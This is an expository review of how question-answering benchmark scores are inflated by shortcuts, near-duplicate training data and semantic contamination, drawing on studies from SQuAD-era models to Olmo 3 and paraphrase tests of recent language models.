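The more words an answerable question shared with its passage, the more of the five models got it right. This alone doesn't show bad reading, because shared words also help people find the relevant sentence. The impossible questions are stronger evidence, because as overlap rose, fewer models correctly indicated that the passage had no answer. The models had apparently learned to give an answer wherever the words matched, and they also did this on datasets they had not trained on.

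For more than half of the questions in SQuAD and Natural Questions, at least three of the five models answered correctly. Only one of the five had trained on the dataset being tested, so at least two models that had not trained on it got each of these questions right. Sen and Saffari recommend discarding questions that a program can solve through high overlap between question and passage or by picking the first named entity. This would make the reading test harder, but it would not remove near-duplicates of training questions.

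### Scores earned without reading

Sen and Saffari then altered the data to find out what the models needed. In the tests below, they changed only the test questions or passages, not the models. They shuffled the sentences of the passage, inserted a filler word such as "really" into the question, or deleted all or most of the question. The scores are again F1.

| Dataset | Unchanged | Shuffled sentences | Filler word | First word of question only | No question |
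|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 22.8 | 49.5 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 67.6 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 31.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 54.8 | 26.3 | 13.4 |

#### Missing question words

The Natural Questions model keeps 68% of its score when it is given only the first word of each question. That word is often enough to guess the answer, for example when it is "who" and the passage names only one person. Sen and Saffari wrote a simple program that returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and so on. It scores 35.9 on Natural Questions and 30.0 on SQuAD without any training on the datasets.

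The SQuAD model scores higher with no question (49.5) than with one word (22.8). Sen and Saffari attribute the rise mainly to impossible questions, for which "unanswerable" is the correct response. A model can give that response without seeing the question, so the 49.5 is poor evidence that it can find answers in a passage without knowing the question.

#### Shuffled sentences

SQuAD and QuAC scores barely change when the sentences are out of order. Sen and Saffari conclude that many questions do not require a model to understand the structure of a paragraph. They are right, but this is mostly due to the questions themselves. For example, a reader asked what makes precipitation fall needs only the sentence that mentions gravity. When Miller and colleagues examined 192 questions from the original SQuAD by hand, only 8.9% required reasoning over several sentences, so even a careful reader would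 be expected to lose roughly as much from shuffling as the models' 7% or so.

Shuffling the passages lowers BERT's score on TriviaQA by a third. The passages average 746 words, but BERT could process only 384 tokens at a time, so they had to be split into overlapping pieces. Shuffling can move a clue and its answer into different pieces, which may explain some of the drop.

#### Random training answers

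In another experiment, Sen and Saffari replaced the answers to 10%, 50% or 90% of the answerable training questions with random strings from the same passage. They then trained new models on the corrupted data and scored them on the original answerable test questions.

| Random training answers | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 46.8 | 70.6 | 20.3 | 56.3 |
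| 10% | 77.1 | 36.6 | 68.1 | 16.4 | 50.8 |
| 50% | 73.9 | 10.9 | 60.5 | 1.8 | 30.2 |
| 90% | 32.1 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

When 90% of the training answers are random, the SQuAD model keeps 41% of its score and the Natural Questions model keeps 27%. Sen and Saffari call this suspicious and infer that some test questions are trivial to answer.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned from the training questions that still had the right answer, about 8,000 of the at least 80,000 answerable ones in SQuAD 2.0. Correct answers share a consistent pattern, which a model could learn despite the random answers around them. Hartill and colleagues describe earlier experiments outside language processing in which neural networks learned the real pattern from partly random labels while also memorizing the noise. SQuAD and Natural Questions also have by far the shortest passages, at about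 120 and 96 words, so there are fewer wrong answers to choose from. The result is compatible with trivial questions but does not establish that there are many.

#### Filler words and negation

Adding filler words to a test question, such as changing "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who really was the Norse leader", should not change the answer, but it lowers scores by 2 to 6 points. Sen and Saffari point out that the SQuAD model scored higher when half the training answers were random (73.9) than when the test questions contained filler words (69.5). However, the first score covers only answerable questions, while the second covers all questions. Relative to their own baselines, the scores fell by 4.6 and 6.1 points respectively, so the filler words still did more harm, but by a smaller margin.

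Negating a question should change its answer, but most models fail this test. Sen and Saffari negated each question, as in "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and counted how often the model still gave the original answer, so a lower score is better.

| Dataset | Original question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.6 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 68.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 16.1 |
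| NewsQA | 60.1 | 52.3 |

The SQuAD model's apparently perfect understanding of negation may reflect a pattern in its training data. Among SQuAD's training questions, 85% of those containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. In the other datasets, fewer than half of the questions with these words are unanswerable. SQuAD's crowdworkers often wrote unanswerable questions by adding a negative, so a model can learn to treat negative words as a sign that a question is unanswerable without understanding how they change its meaning.

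The negation scores probably cover only answerable questions. If the SQuAD model labelled nearly every negated question unanswerable, it would have got the originally unanswerable ones right and scored far more than 2.0 on the full test set. On answerable questions alone, the Natural Questions model's score falls only from 70.6 to 68.9 under negation, so negation has almost no effect on its answers.

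All these tests show that models can score well without doing the reading that a benchmark is supposed to measure. They don't show that a model remembered a particular training question, since the shortcuts would work just as well on a test set with no repeats.

### Questions unlike anything in training

Hartill and colleagues looked for test questions that a model could not have answered by recalling similar training questions. They used BART, which without documents had scored close to zero on questions whose answers were absent from training. In this study, BART had passages to read or answer options to choose from.

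#### Measuring similarity

They turned each question, together with its passage or answer options, into one embedding and each answer into another. They then compared every test item with every training item, using the cosine of the angle between embeddings, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

similarity = 100 × (cosine of the question embeddings + cosine of the answer embeddings) / 2.

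This can catch repeats that share few consecutive words. One test question asks for a tool that indicates air pressure, and a training question asks which weather instrument measures air pressure. The answer to both is "barometer", and the pair scores 95.

Hartill and colleagues kept only test questions whose most similar training item had a similarity score below 60. They chose this threshold by trying several and reading the ten most similar pairs left in each dataset. At 60, they found no pairs in which memorizing the training item would help. The lowest-scoring pair they found that did look memorizable scored well above 60.

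The threshold is strict. If two answers are identical, the answer half of the formula contributes 50 points, so the question cosine must be below 0.2 for the pair to pass. Questions with common answers rarely meet this condition. Small numbers such as 1 and 2 are especially common answers, so Hartill and colleagues excluded all questions with numerical answers from two of their test sets.

As a further precaution, they dropped any question whose answer shared a word with the answer to its most similar training item. This removed one pair that had passed the threshold, at 59.99, in which the questions were unrelated but the answers were "Pacific islander" and "the Pacific islands". They call the remaining questions "unmemorisable".

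The ban applies only to the most similar training item, because applying it to every training item would have removed too many questions. The answer to an unmemorisable question can therefore still occur elsewhere in training, so the question isn't necessarily a no-overlap question.

Embeddings also measure similarity of meaning imperfectly. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even embedding models trained to recognize similar meanings do poorly when two texts share most of their words but differ in an attribute or a relation. Here that mistake would mostly be harmless, because the filter would remove questions that were not real repeats. Missing a paraphrase would be more serious, and the manual checks were meant to catch those cases.

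#### Two models, the same questions

Similar and dissimilar questions may differ in difficulty, which would confound a comparison of their scores. Hartill and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the test questions fixed and changing the training data. They trained one version of BART on a mixture of standard question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, and another on the same mixture plus two artificial datasets that Geva, Gupta and Berant had designed to teach simple numerical reasoning. One artificial item lists the field goal yards of two American football teams, and the model must say which team had fewer.

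If the second version did better on questions unlike any training item, artificial or not, the gain could not come from remembering a similar question. It also could not come from anything BART had memorized from its original general text, because both versions started from the same model.

Neither version had trained on any of the seven test datasets. DROP's questions about paragraphs often involve comparing or counting, and DROP-CS contains altered versions of those questions. ROPES provides a general principle and a situation to apply it to. Sen and Saffari also used NewsQA. PIQA, CommonsenseQA and QASC are multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. The table gives mean scores from three training runs of each version, using F1 for the first four datasets and accuracy for the others.

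| Dataset | All questions: without / with extra data | Unmemorisable questions | Score on these: without / with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 40.2 / 46.5 | 652 | 41.7 / 45.5 |
| DROP-CS | 32.0 / 38.2 | 110 | 38.5 / 42.2 |
| ROPES | 41.2 / 51.9 | 197 | 41.9 / 52.6 |
| NewsQA | 57.3 / 56.6 | 759 | 53.4 / 51.4 |
| PIQA | 63.5 / 62.3 | 588 | 60.3 / 60.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.6 / 55.4 | 129 | 60.7 / 61.0 |
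| QASC | 37.7 / 36.2 | 99 | 36.4 / 33.7 |

On the unmemorisable questions, scores rose by a relative 9.0% on DROP (about 4 points) and 25.7% on ROPES (about 11 points). No other change was statistically significant. The gain on DROP-CS was about as large as on DROP, but with only 110 questions it could be due to chance.

The evidence for DROP is modest. The 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from 0.5 to 7.0 points, and one such result among seven datasets could occur by chance. But Geva and colleagues had designed the artificial data specifically to help with DROP, so one would have predicted a gain there. The interval for ROPES runs from 4.8 to 16.7 points, and that gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

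#### Did BART learn to reason?

Hartill and colleagues think the artificial data taught BART numerical reasoning that it could apply to new questions, though they acknowledge that the experiment cannot identify the mechanism. The gain on ROPES may have a simpler explanation. All the ROPES questions they print offer two options, such as whether storage costs went up at 7 PM or 6 PM. Choosing at random would score about 50 on such questions, and BART's score rose from 42 to 53. If most of the dataset looks like this, BART may have learned only to answer with one of the two options, which the questions about two football teams would also encourage.

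Even then, BART would have learned a way of responding from one set of questions and used it on questions unlike any of them, which is not the same as memorizing an answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence against pure recall than for reasoning.

The scores before the extra training support the same conclusion. Averaged over the seven datasets, the first version of BART scored about one point higher on the unmemorisable questions than on all questions. The two groups may differ in difficulty, and datasets that BART never trained on should contain few repeats anyway, but the scores show no sign of the collapse that Lewis and colleagues saw.

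The two results are compatible because they measure different abilities. BART could answer a new factual question without documents only if it had stored the fact, and it had stored very few facts beyond those in its training questions. When given a passage, it could answer from text it had never seen. So it is fair to say that BART only memorizes when it answers closed-book factual questions, but not when it answers from a passage.

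Hartill and colleagues added useful training data and did not remove near-duplicates, so their experiment does not show how many points repeated questions add to a reading-comprehension score.

### Newer models and newer tests

BERT and BART are tiny by current standards. Researchers now mostly test general-purpose language models, which receive the passage in their prompt and may not have been fine-tuned on the dataset. Their training data is so large that it could easily include an old benchmark and its passages. One remedy is to ask questions about text written after the model was trained.

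In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a program that collects the last 24 hours of news and has a language model write multiple-choice questions about it. Each daily benchmark has about 2,000 questions and costs roughly four dollars. They tested 26 models on questions from 22 March 2025, first without the article and then with it. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Without the article | With the article |
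|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 28.2% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26.6% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.7% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 96.6% |

Nearly every model above a billion parameters scored over 90% with the article, and none scored above 60% without it. Memory of a repeated question can hardly explain the high scores, because the facts were new and the same models did far worse without the article. However, some questions were less fresh than intended. One asked in which year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed, and human reviewers judged only 66% of a sample to be both clear and fresh. Stale questions mainly raise the scores that models get without the article.

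These questions may also be easy to match to their articles. BM25, which only compares words, found the right article more often than two neural search programs, and Li and colleagues suggest that distinctive names and phrases helped it. Sen and Saffari warned about this kind of clue. A score of 95% shows that a model can find a stated fact in unfamiliar text, but not that it could do so if the question used different words from the text.

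*NOLIMA* (2025) minimizes the words a question shares with the sentence that answers it, so that models cannot rely on matching words. In one example, a long text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat Brandade. The model has to know that Brandade contains fish. The overlap between the question and the sentence about Stuart is zero by Sen and Saffari's formula.

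Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted this test and required models to cite the lines that supported their answers. They also wrote an easier test in which the two relevant facts stood out from the surrounding text. On that test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash got at least 98% right in texts of up to a million characters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got at least 93% right in texts of up to 700,000 characters. In a version of the harder test with two relevant sentences, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still cited the main one at least 95% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 65% of the time. So some recent models, but not all, have largely overcome the weakness that Sen and Saffari found in BERT.

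Background knowledge is a bigger complication now than it was for BERT. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) again deletes part of the input, this time using 1,519 yes/no questions about biomedicine. Without the passage, language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. On the three most recent test sets, a classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the wording probably didn't reveal the answers. The most likely explanation is that the models already had a good deal of biomedical knowledge.

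Such knowledge hurts performance when it conflicts with the passage. Banerjee and colleagues also tried a version of their test in which one of the relevant sentences contradicted common knowledge. Accuracy fell from 79% to 72% for GLM-5.2 and from 28% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B, both open models. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tests the more drastic solution of training models to recall fewer facts. Given the passage, these models answered SQuAD and Natural Questions more accurately than ordinary models trained for comparison.

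## Semantic duplicates in the training data of an open language model

Annotators looked for repeats in Natural Questions by comparing test questions with about 79,000 training questions. A language model's training data is far too large to check this way. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the models then trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The post-training data that followed included about two million example prompts with answers. The institute published all of this data, so outsiders can search it, which they cannot do for most commercial models.

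Language models wrote much of the newest training data. Most of the models in *K2-Horizon*, a technical report from November 2026, trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. For part of the synthetic text, the developers took questions from Quora and Natural Questions and had a language model write five follow-up questions for each. A language model then wrote over a billion documents based on the results. Training data can therefore include text that derives from a benchmark question but shares hardly any of its words.

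### Filters that look for shared strings

Developers usually remove test items by searching the training data for strings of words that also occur in a benchmark. The filter in *K2-Horizon* looks for eight matching tokens in a row, extends each match as far as it goes and deletes the document if the overlap is large enough. It deleted 88,625 documents, and most of the matches were near-exact copies. According to the report, the filter cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

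*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) compares the filters developers disclosed for nine models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named compares text rather than meaning. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a filter based on meaning, but it gives no details.

Copies that a string filter catches don't always raise scores. Ettinger and colleagues trained two versions of a model on 100 billion tokens, one with filtering and one without. Filtering substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP. But the filter also removed over 60,000 of DROP's own training examples, so the lower score there may reflect the loss of both legitimate training data and memorized answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained on filtered data scored higher,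 even though the unfiltered data contained the entire benchmark. This is probably because the copies were formatted differently from the test.

### Rephrased test items in 2023

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that rewording easily defeats filters that look for matching strings of words. They had a language model reword the questions in three benchmarks, trained small models on the rewordings and tested the models on the originals. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, the score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. On GSM8K, it rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. A filter that looks for matching ten-word strings caught none of the reworded MMLU questions in a sample they tested.

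The MMLU models were trained for 16 passes over rewordings of the test set, many more than anyone would expect by accident. Yang and colleagues also looked for accidental rewordings in real training data, using embeddings to find candidates and GPT-4 to judge them. In samples from three large collections, they found rewordings of between 8.5% and 18.9% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. A synthetic dataset written by an OpenAI model, which they counted separately, contained rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems, or 12.8%.

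They found far fewer for MMLU, with rewordings of 76 of its 14,042 questions in one training set. One of these MMLU questions asks what type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich, and the matching training question asks what the meat in a Reuben sandwich is. This is the kind of near-duplicate that Lewis and colleagues counted.

The models had trained on rewordings of every test question, so the experiment could not show whether training on duplicates of some questions also helps models answer others.

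### Searching Olmo 3 by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of items from four benchmarks. MBPP has short Python exercises for beginners, and CodeForces has problems from programming competitions. ZebraLogic has logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid from a list of clues. MuSR, the only question-answering benchmark of the four, asks multiple-choice questions about short stories. The experiments use its 250 murder mysteries, in which a model has to decide which of two suspects is guilty.

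The search covered all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the earlier training data, about 250 gigabytes of text. A program turned each training text and each test item into an embedding, then listed the texts with the highest cosine similarity to each item. The language model Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each listed text was a duplicate of the test item, and a second pass rechecked the pairs it flagged.

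Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate among their 100 nearest texts. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. For MuSR, the nearest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found no duplicates when they read them.

The search also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely cause. But the score had risen more than twice as much in the previous stage, from 18% to 28.4%, and they found no copies in that stage's data. Some of the later rise could also come from better reasoning.

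#### What counts as a duplicate

A semantic duplicate can be much less similar to its test item than the near-duplicates that Lewis and colleagues counted. In principle, a training item qualifies if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For example, one MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. A programmer can solve the first problem with the method for the second, but has to think of counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1.

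The researchers sorted 2,350 of the pairs they had found by form.

| Form of duplication | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Training problem is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
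| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The first four rows are closest to what earlier sections call a repeat, but they make up only 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. So probably well under 75.9% of CodeForces problems have a true rewording in the data, though the percentages of pairs don't show how far under.

Under the even looser instructions for the second pass, the model was to accept a pair if the training problem supplied significant algorithmic insight needed for a major part of the test problem. Someone with that insight may still be unable to solve the whole problem.

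Even when the problem is the same, the answer stored with it may be of little use. The post-training data contains a near-copy of a CodeForces problem about splitting a string, with a Python program as the answer. That program goes through every substring, and a string of the maximum allowed length, 200,000 characters, has about 20 billion of them, so the program would almost certainly exceed any competition's time limit.

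#### Errors by the judge

To check the judge, the researchers labelled a sample of pairs by hand and had the model label each pair ten times. Kappa across the ten runs was 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.90 for MBPP, so the model was consistent with itself. The comparison with the human labels is more informative because it tests whether the model's labels were correct.

On CodeForces, the model mostly erred by missing duplicates. It failed to recognize about 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. On MBPP, it also accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates. With 100 candidates per problem, if these errors were independent and nothing corrected them, a problem with no real duplicate would have a 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% chance of getting at least one false duplicate.

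The MBPP result does not depend on the long list of candidates. For about 90% of MBPP problems, the single nearest text was already a duplicate, and an error rate of 4.5% could not produce that. The figure for CodeForces is 28%. The high MBPP figure is unsurprising because the exercises include keeping the even numbers in a list and finding the volume of a sphere. Many people will have written the same few lines without seeing the benchmark.

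### Why the filters miss them

Spiesberger and colleagues point out that standard filters miss semantic duplicates because two texts can have the same content and very different wording. In one pair they found, the test item asks in English for a Python function that sorts a dictionary by value, and the training text is a line of Python with an instruction in Chinese. The two items have almost no strings in common, and a string filter sensitive enough to match them would also delete much unrelated code.

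Developers have begun to use filters that work more like the researchers' own search. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes a filter that finds possible duplicates using both shared strings and embeddings, then has a language model judge them. The developers tested it on over 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations. The judge recognized 87.5% of those from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged only one unrelated text. The filter removed 20,671 samples from the models' post-training data, which matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

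That 6.0% is much lower than the rates for MBPP and CodeForces, but the two searches covered different benchmarks and data. The newer filter also removes a sample only if the judge rates the contamination as severe. Few developers would want to remove every semantic duplicate of MBPP, because that would delete much of the ordinary teaching material on programming.

### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

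To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR and tested it on both halves. MuSR suits this because each story comes from a stored outline of clues that a program can use to generate new stories. Some duplicates were new stories generated from the same outline. Others changed one suspicious fact, or all the clues about the innocent suspect, without changing who was guilty or the reasoning needed to work it out. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a worked solution for each story, and Olmo 3 was trained on the stories and solutions together.

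The researchers also tested the models on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, as a control. If training had made Olmo 3 better at solving mysteries in general, its score there should have risen too.

| Olmo 3 trained on | Duplicated half | Other half | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 66.0 (whole set) | – | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New stories from the same outlines | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
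| One suspicious fact changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| All clues about the innocent suspect changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |

Training on copies or duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 to 22 points on both halves, while the TrueDetective score barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on new items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

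#### Why this is not recall of single answers

When BART answered a repeated question in Natural Questions from memory, the training question helped only with that test question. For example, knowing who voiced Max in *A Goofy Movie* doesn't help answer a question about the conquest of the Incas. That fits the result in *PAQ*, where BART's final round of training helped only on repeated questions. But the MuSR gain is just as large on questions that had no duplicate in the training set.

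The usual comparison of repeated and new questions would miss this effect entirely. Let U₀ be the model's score on the unduplicated questions if its training data had contained no duplicates at all. The total inflation is then

S − U₀ = p(R − U) + (U − U₀).

The measurements in earlier sections cover only the first term. For the model trained on new stories from the same outlines, p is 0.5, so the first term is 0.5 × (85.8 − 86.2) = −0.2 points. The second term is 86.2 − 66.0 = 20.2 points. A researcher who split the test questions by whether they had a duplicate, as Lewis and colleagues did, would conclude that duplicates had no effect.

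The model seems to have learned how to approach this kind of story, probably from the worked solutions. When the solutions came from GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker teacher that gets 84.0% of the mysteries right, the trained models reached only 81 to 83%. For the untouched half of the test, the training stories are other stories from the same generator, not duplicates. Fresh stories unrelated to any test item might therefore have helped just as much, but the researchers do not report training on any.

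Their comparison with similar texts cannot answer this question. It shows that the texts in Olmo 3's training data closest to MuSR don't help, but even those aren't very similar to it.

Factual questions probably leave less room for this kind of learning, because each needs its own fact, but the gains from reinforcement learning in *Beyond Reasoning* suggest they leave some.

### A more realistic dose

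Training a model only on half a benchmark is an extreme case. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are in real training data. For each MBPP problem, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of training texts were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training texts.

They then mixed duplicates of MuSR into ordinary post-training data at that rate. Of the 10,000 training examples, 500 (5%) were duplicates, four for each of 125 stories. A clean version of the training set had no duplicates, and a third version had exact copies instead. They trained three models on each version, with ten passes through the data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

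| Model | Half of MuSR | Before training | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Duplicated | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Other | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Duplicated | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Duplicated | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Other | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

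On the half without duplicates, the models trained on semantic duplicates beat the clean ones by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points. All three differences are statistically significant, though Olmo's is only narrowly so (p = 0.037).

Recall and shallow generalization can occur together. Both Qwen models got nearly every exactly copied story right, which looks like memorization, but they also improved on stories they had not been trained on.

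The result for Olmo is weaker than it looks from the 11.4-point gap. Halfway through training, the clean model scored 57.4% on the unseen half and the model with semantic duplicates scored 56.5%. By the end, the clean model had fallen to 51.0% and the other had risen to 62.4%. More than half of the final gap comes from the clean model getting worse. Guessing between two suspects would score 50%, so the clean model finished near chance, about where it had started.

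The duplicate rate is also less realistic than it sounds. The researchers took it from MBPP, whose exercises are so basic that people keep reinventing them, and applied it to MuSR, for which they found no duplicates. If 4 in 10,000 texts duplicated each of MBPP's 257 test problems, these duplicates would make up about a tenth of all training texts, unless many texts duplicated several problems. A rate taken from CodeForces, where duplicates are rarer, would have been lower.

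### How far the result extends

The claim that the MuSR gains are shallow rests mainly on TrueDetective, where Olmo 3 scores close to chance. A model that can barely do a test may get somewhat better at the underlying skill without its score changing. Qwen3-8B did improve modestly on TrueDetective after training on semantic duplicates. Olmo 3's scores on six general benchmarks changed by no more than 1.4 points, and it was well above chance on several of them, but these benchmarks have little in common with murder mysteries.

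Results differed on MBPP. Training on exact copies of half the problems raised accuracy on that half from 46.4% to 63.0% but left the other half almost unchanged, at 48.8%, which looks like ordinary recall. Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the two halves to 55.1% and 53.6%, respectively. It also raised the score on HumanEval, the control, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a bigger gain than on MBPP.

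*Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that this happened because the duplicates were varied enough to require some generalization. The solutions may also have helped. Claude Opus 4.5 had written several different programs for each problem, with a comment explaining every line, which could well teach a small model to program better. If so, at least part of the gain was a real improvement in programming.

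On ZebraLogic, training on semantic duplicates hardly helped. When the duplicates were made by paraphrasing the puzzles, reordering the clues or replacing colours with shapes, accuracy on the unseen half stayed within a point of the original 36.9%. Combining all three changes lowered it to 28.4%. Training on exact copies raised accuracy on the unseen half to 43.4%, with no change on the control. But Olmo 3 had already trained on copies of about half the benchmark, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it.

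Semantic duplicates produced a clear case of shallow generalization on only one of the three benchmarks, the one without natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data. On MBPP, where natural duplicates are widespread, the gains spread to another benchmark. The study shows that duplicates are common and can inflate scores on questions they don't duplicate. Finding out how many points they added to Olmo 3's published scores would require removing the duplicates and training the model again, which the study did not do.

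### Is covering every task a legitimate aim?

Spiesberger and colleagues raise a basic objection to their own project, which is that developers may want to put every common task into the training data rather than build a model that copes with tasks unlike any it was trained on. A model trained that way could be very useful even if all its generalization were shallow.

The researchers accept this as a valid position, but they argue that developers who take it should say openly that they have given up the separation between training and test data that people usually rely on when they interpret a score. They add that a model that fills in the gaps between familiar examples, however well, may not be equivalent in practice to one that can handle unfamiliar tasks.

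The first reply is hard to dispute because it would require only disclosure. The second is plausible, but the experiments give it limited support because the best evidence of narrow gains depends on a weak control.

How much the objection matters depends on why someone is looking at the score. A programmer who needs a function that keeps the even numbers in a list has no reason to care whether the model has already seen a hundred such functions. But few people need a model to solve computer-generated murder mysteries. People look at MuSR scores to judge how well a model reasons about other texts, so a 20-point gain limited to MuSR is misleading.

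## Testing models whose training data are not public

Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's published training data for duplicates. Most leading models' training data are private, so outsiders can only ask a model questions and try to infer from its answers whether those questions were in its training data.

### Rewording the questions

Rewording a question should make it harder for a model that has memorized the original wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests this on six models with 100 MMLU questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points when the new wording referred to things indirectly, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper treats these falls as evidence of contamination. But the 100 questions cover six subjects, or about 17 questions each, so three rewordings that no model could follow would produce most of the fall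 in law.

A larger experiment, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026), gives more general reasons for doubt. GPT-4.1 mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning or shared at least 80% of their words with the original. Human annotators judged about 1,250 of the remaining question pairs and found 92 to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the benchmark. The researchers turned off random sampling, so any change in a model's answer had to come from the wording.

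They tested 13 models: four from OpenAI, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to GPT-4.1 (2025); Llama 3 and 3.1 (2024); Qwen2.5 (2024); and six sizes of Qwen3 (2025). Two of the four benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, consist of factual questions. SimpleQA's questions are short and have a single answer, while TruthfulQA's are questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The table gives some results in percent. The majority verdict is the most common verdict across all wordings of a question, and the last column gives the share of questions whose majority verdict differs from the verdict on the original wording.

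| Model | Benchmark | Right, original wording | Right, majority verdict | Different verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 75.1 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.8 | 28.8 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | TruthfulQA | 47.4 | 50.8 | 15.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 80.6 | 82.1 | 12.7 |

Accuracy barely changes in most rows, but the verdict on individual questions changes often and in both directions. GSM8K answers are either right or wrong, so we can calculate the share of questions that changed in each direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 1.5 points while its verdict changed on 12.7% of the questions, so it must have gone from wrong to right on about 7.1% and from right to wrong on about 5.6%.

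The factual benchmarks have a third verdict, "not attempted", so the last column overstates how often a correct answer becomes incorrect or the reverse. Qwen3 1.7B gets about 1% of SimpleQA right under either measure, yet 21.8% of its verdicts change, so nearly all of those changes must be between a wrong answer and no answer. Still, Faghih and colleagues found many questions on every benchmark that a model failed in the original wording but answered correctly in a paraphrase, which memory of the original wording cannot explain.

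This instability alone can create an apparent fall in accuracy. Suppose a model has never seen a benchmark and has a 70% chance of answering any wording of any question correctly. If an auditor rewords only the questions it answered correctly, its accuracy on them will drop from 100% to about 70%, even though it had memorized none of them. Rewording only the questions it got wrong will raise its accuracy on those from 0% to about 70%.

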